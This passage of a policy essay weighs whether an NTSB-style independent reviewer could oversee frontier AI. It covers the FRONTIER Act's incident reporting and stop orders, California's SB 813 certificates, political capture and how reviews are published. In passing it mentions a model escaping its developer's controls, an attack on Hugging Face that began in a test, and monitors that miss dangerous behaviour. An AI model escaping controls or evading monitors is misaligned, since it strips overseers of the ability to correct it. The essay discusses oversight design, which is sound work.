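NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* lists an acceptance rate of 80.5 per cent for 1988 and 82.2 per cent for 2008. The rate changed so little between those years that it may be cumulative. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable in 2025, an acceptance rate of 88 per cent. Pimentel, an aviation journalist, found a similar figure in a fact sheet from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA said that it and the board agree on a course of action about 80 per cent of the time.

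The 88 per cent figure excludes recommendations that are still open, some of them old. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that recommendations after aviation disasters can wait for years while agencies weigh their cost, and that people have died in further accidents in the meantime. Some agencies also act on a much smaller share of recommendations than the FAA says it does. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reported a journalism centre's finding that the federal rail regulator had acted on only five of 81.

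Even a famous disaster doesn't guarantee that safety recommendations will be acted on. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB finished its investigation about a year later and made 50 recommendations. Six months later, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the country was no closer to addressing many of the serious safety gaps, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

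### Would the method work for AI?

The NTSB has several advantages that an AI reviewer would lack. Everyone knows when an airliner has crashed, but a developer may be the only one who knows that a model has escaped its controls. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Airliners also carry flight recorders, whereas AI developers largely decide which records to keep. And the FAA can turn the board's advice into a binding rule, but no American agency has general power to set safety rules for frontier models.

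The board's method is also slow. A full investigation can take a year, so the method suits an incident like the Hugging Face attack better than a release decision. The board can issue urgent recommendations before an investigation ends, but NTSB's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* lists only 14 of these among the year's 131 recommendations.

The rule on lawsuits would be easier to copy, but the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent for AI developers. It would make developers and IVOs keep unredacted assessment reports for at least five years, so people suing a developer could presumably demand them. A developer that expects this will be careful about what it tells an IVO. Keeping the reports out of court completely would be unfair to victims, though, because most of the evidence is inside the company. A reasonable compromise would let courts see the facts in a report but not the reviewer's conclusions.

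### Certificates that protect the developer

The first version of California's SB 813 would have had courts presume that a developer with a certificate had taken reasonable care. If a developer expects to pay $400 million in damages over a model and a certificate would reduce that by a quarter, the certificate is worth $100 million, probably far more than the review costs. This adds to the temptation to shop for a lenient certifier. The politician who designates certifiers also controls access to this legal benefit.

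The bill's sponsor, Fathom, presented lower legal risk as a way to align companies' incentives with safety. The drawback is that it could have made it harder for injured people to win in court. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness. Under this version, they would also have had to persuade a court that a state-approved expert was wrong, using evidence that the developer mostly held. The developer might also have changed the model since the review.

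A January 2026 Senate staff analysis, hosted by CalMatters, lists the bill's opponents, including Consumer Attorneys of California, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and several business groups. It also includes a warning from the Senate's appropriations committee that the presumption could encourage more lawsuits and make them more complex.

Voluntary review needs some incentive, and taking away legal protection removes a powerful one. In the same analysis, the trade group TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives and sufficient guardrails". The FRONTIER Act leaves developers open to lawsuits, but it doesn't need to offer legal protection as an incentive because its reviews would be compulsory.

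### Orders to stop a model

Most of what an IVO produced under the FRONTIER Act would be advice. The bill doesn't require the developer to make the corrections an IVO recommends, though the Under Secretary's rules might. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push for corrections before a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives sets out these steps for an imminent catastrophic risk:

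1. The IVO refers the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of reaching its conclusion.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. The developer must first get a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds the danger too urgent.
3. The developer has ten days to request a further, expedited hearing. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order, show that adequate evidence supports it, and decide within 30 days of the request.
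4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable only on a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Anyone who broke an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to ten years in prison.

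The developer's right to a hearing would give it limited protection. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, would judge the Secretary's own order. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the law had been in force on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI said Astra might be Critical, an order issued that day could have lasted until 21 September, 18 days after the actual release, without any court examining the evidence.

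### Where party pressure could enter

Party pressure would fall mainly on the Secretary, who makes the decision. The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending" but doesn't specify how likely the catastrophe must be, so one Secretary could stop a model that another might allow.

A Commerce Secretary might do nothing to stop a model because the president disapproves of such orders. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" that month. A Secretary who stopped a model then would have contradicted the president, who can dismiss them at any time.

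A Secretary could also use the power against a company the administration dislikes. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement or a referral from an IVO. Even the threat of an order might win a concession in private, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

The bill would bar anyone in the federal government, including the president, from going outside its process to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still give a different reason, and the developer would then have to persuade a court that it was a pretext.

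Inaction would be harder to hide if the Secretary had to answer every referral in writing. The Transportation Secretary already has to answer NTSB recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. An imminent catastrophe would call for a deadline of days. The FRONTIER Act would apparently let state attorneys general sign up to receive referrals, so officials from the other party might learn of a warning that the Secretary ignored. Congress would receive the orders but not the referrals, and it would make sense to send Congress both.

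A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, another part of the president's administration. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

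Both bills could change or lapse. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but a Republican president will still choose the Secretary. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026) predicted that binding rules would be hard to enact.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors are also rewriting it. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a version that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not been published by the end of the month. If that change survives, states could still require reviews when a federal administration is reluctant to act.

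### Does weakness keep a body neutral?

One argument for making the body advisory, that nobody bothers to capture a reviewer who can't compel anything, gets weaker the more often the government follows its advice. Suppose a six-week delay would cost a developer $600 million. If the reviewer can order the delay, the full $600 million depends on its decision. If it can only recommend a delay, and the government follows such advice 80 per cent of the time, a recommendation has an expected cost of $480 million. If the government follows it as rarely as the rail regulator apparently follows the NTSB, in five cases out of 81, the expected cost is about $37 million.

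Having little power therefore protects a reviewer mainly when people ignore it. The Congressional Budget Office can't block a bill, but House Republicans tried to abolish its cost-estimating division in 2017 because its estimates mattered. Politicians have also acted against other bodies with little power. In 2025 Trump removed the NTSB's Democratic vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, and proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board, which can only investigate and recommend. The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* attributes the agency's fall in staff from 445 to 416 by September 2025 to departures and a government-wide hiring freeze, so the fall isn't evidence of retaliation.

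A better reason to keep the reviewer advisory is that it can then report how often a monitor misses dangerous behaviour without deciding how many misses the public should tolerate. That leaves less room for the reviewer's own politics, even when the advice is influential.

The opposite objection is that companies and governments will ignore a weak body. The rail figures support this objection, but the FAA figures suggest that advice can work when the recipient has the power to act and must explain any refusal. Meta's record with its Oversight Board is similarly mixed. AI developers would have more money at stake than most recipients of safety advice, so advice alone would probably fail when it was most expensive to follow. A government official would need the power to enforce the body's advice.

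### What the public gets to read

Advice also has more force when outsiders can judge whether a company's refusal to follow it was reasonable. Buck Shlegeris distinguishes conclusions that rest on the company's secrets from those that rest on the assessor's secrets. A company may need to hide how its monitors work, and an assessor may hide test questions so that developers can't train on them. A second reviewer with clearance could check the hidden questions without publishing them.

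Shlegeris also thinks that easy comparisons between companies help to pressure them but make them less willing to share private information. Pass-or-fail verdicts are very easy to compare, so a reviewer who issues them may learn less than one who describes each company's weaknesses separately.

Every redaction should carry a label that gives the type of material removed, the reason for removing it and the conclusion it supports. The FRONTIER Act would require the type and the reason but not the conclusion. Without all three, a reader can't tell whether the company removed a minor detail or the main evidence. Labels would be especially useful at OpenAI, whose current terms let it ask for the removal of confidential evidence behind a conclusion. The reviewer should also be able to object publicly to a redaction, as METR can at Anthropic.

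Reviewers should also be able to publish signed dissents. The FRONTIER Act would make an IVO's lead assessor certify that the report omits nothing important, but it has no rule for a colleague who disagrees. A dissent prevents a majority from presenting a contested judgement as unanimous. On a panel balanced by party, it could also make a technical dispute look partisan. To reduce that risk, dissenters should have to identify the measurement or inference they reject. For example, two reviewers might agree on how many of Irregular's challenges Astra solved but disagree about what that implies for a hospital's network.

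The company should have a short, fixed period to correct factual errors in the report, but it shouldn't get to negotiate the conclusion. The reviewer should publish the company's comments beside the report. Others affected need the same opportunity, which accident investigations don't always give them. According to AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, the NTSB routinely asks manufacturers for input on its final report, but pilots and their families rarely get to take part. In an investigation of July's attack, Hugging Face should have been able to correct errors on the same terms as OpenAI.
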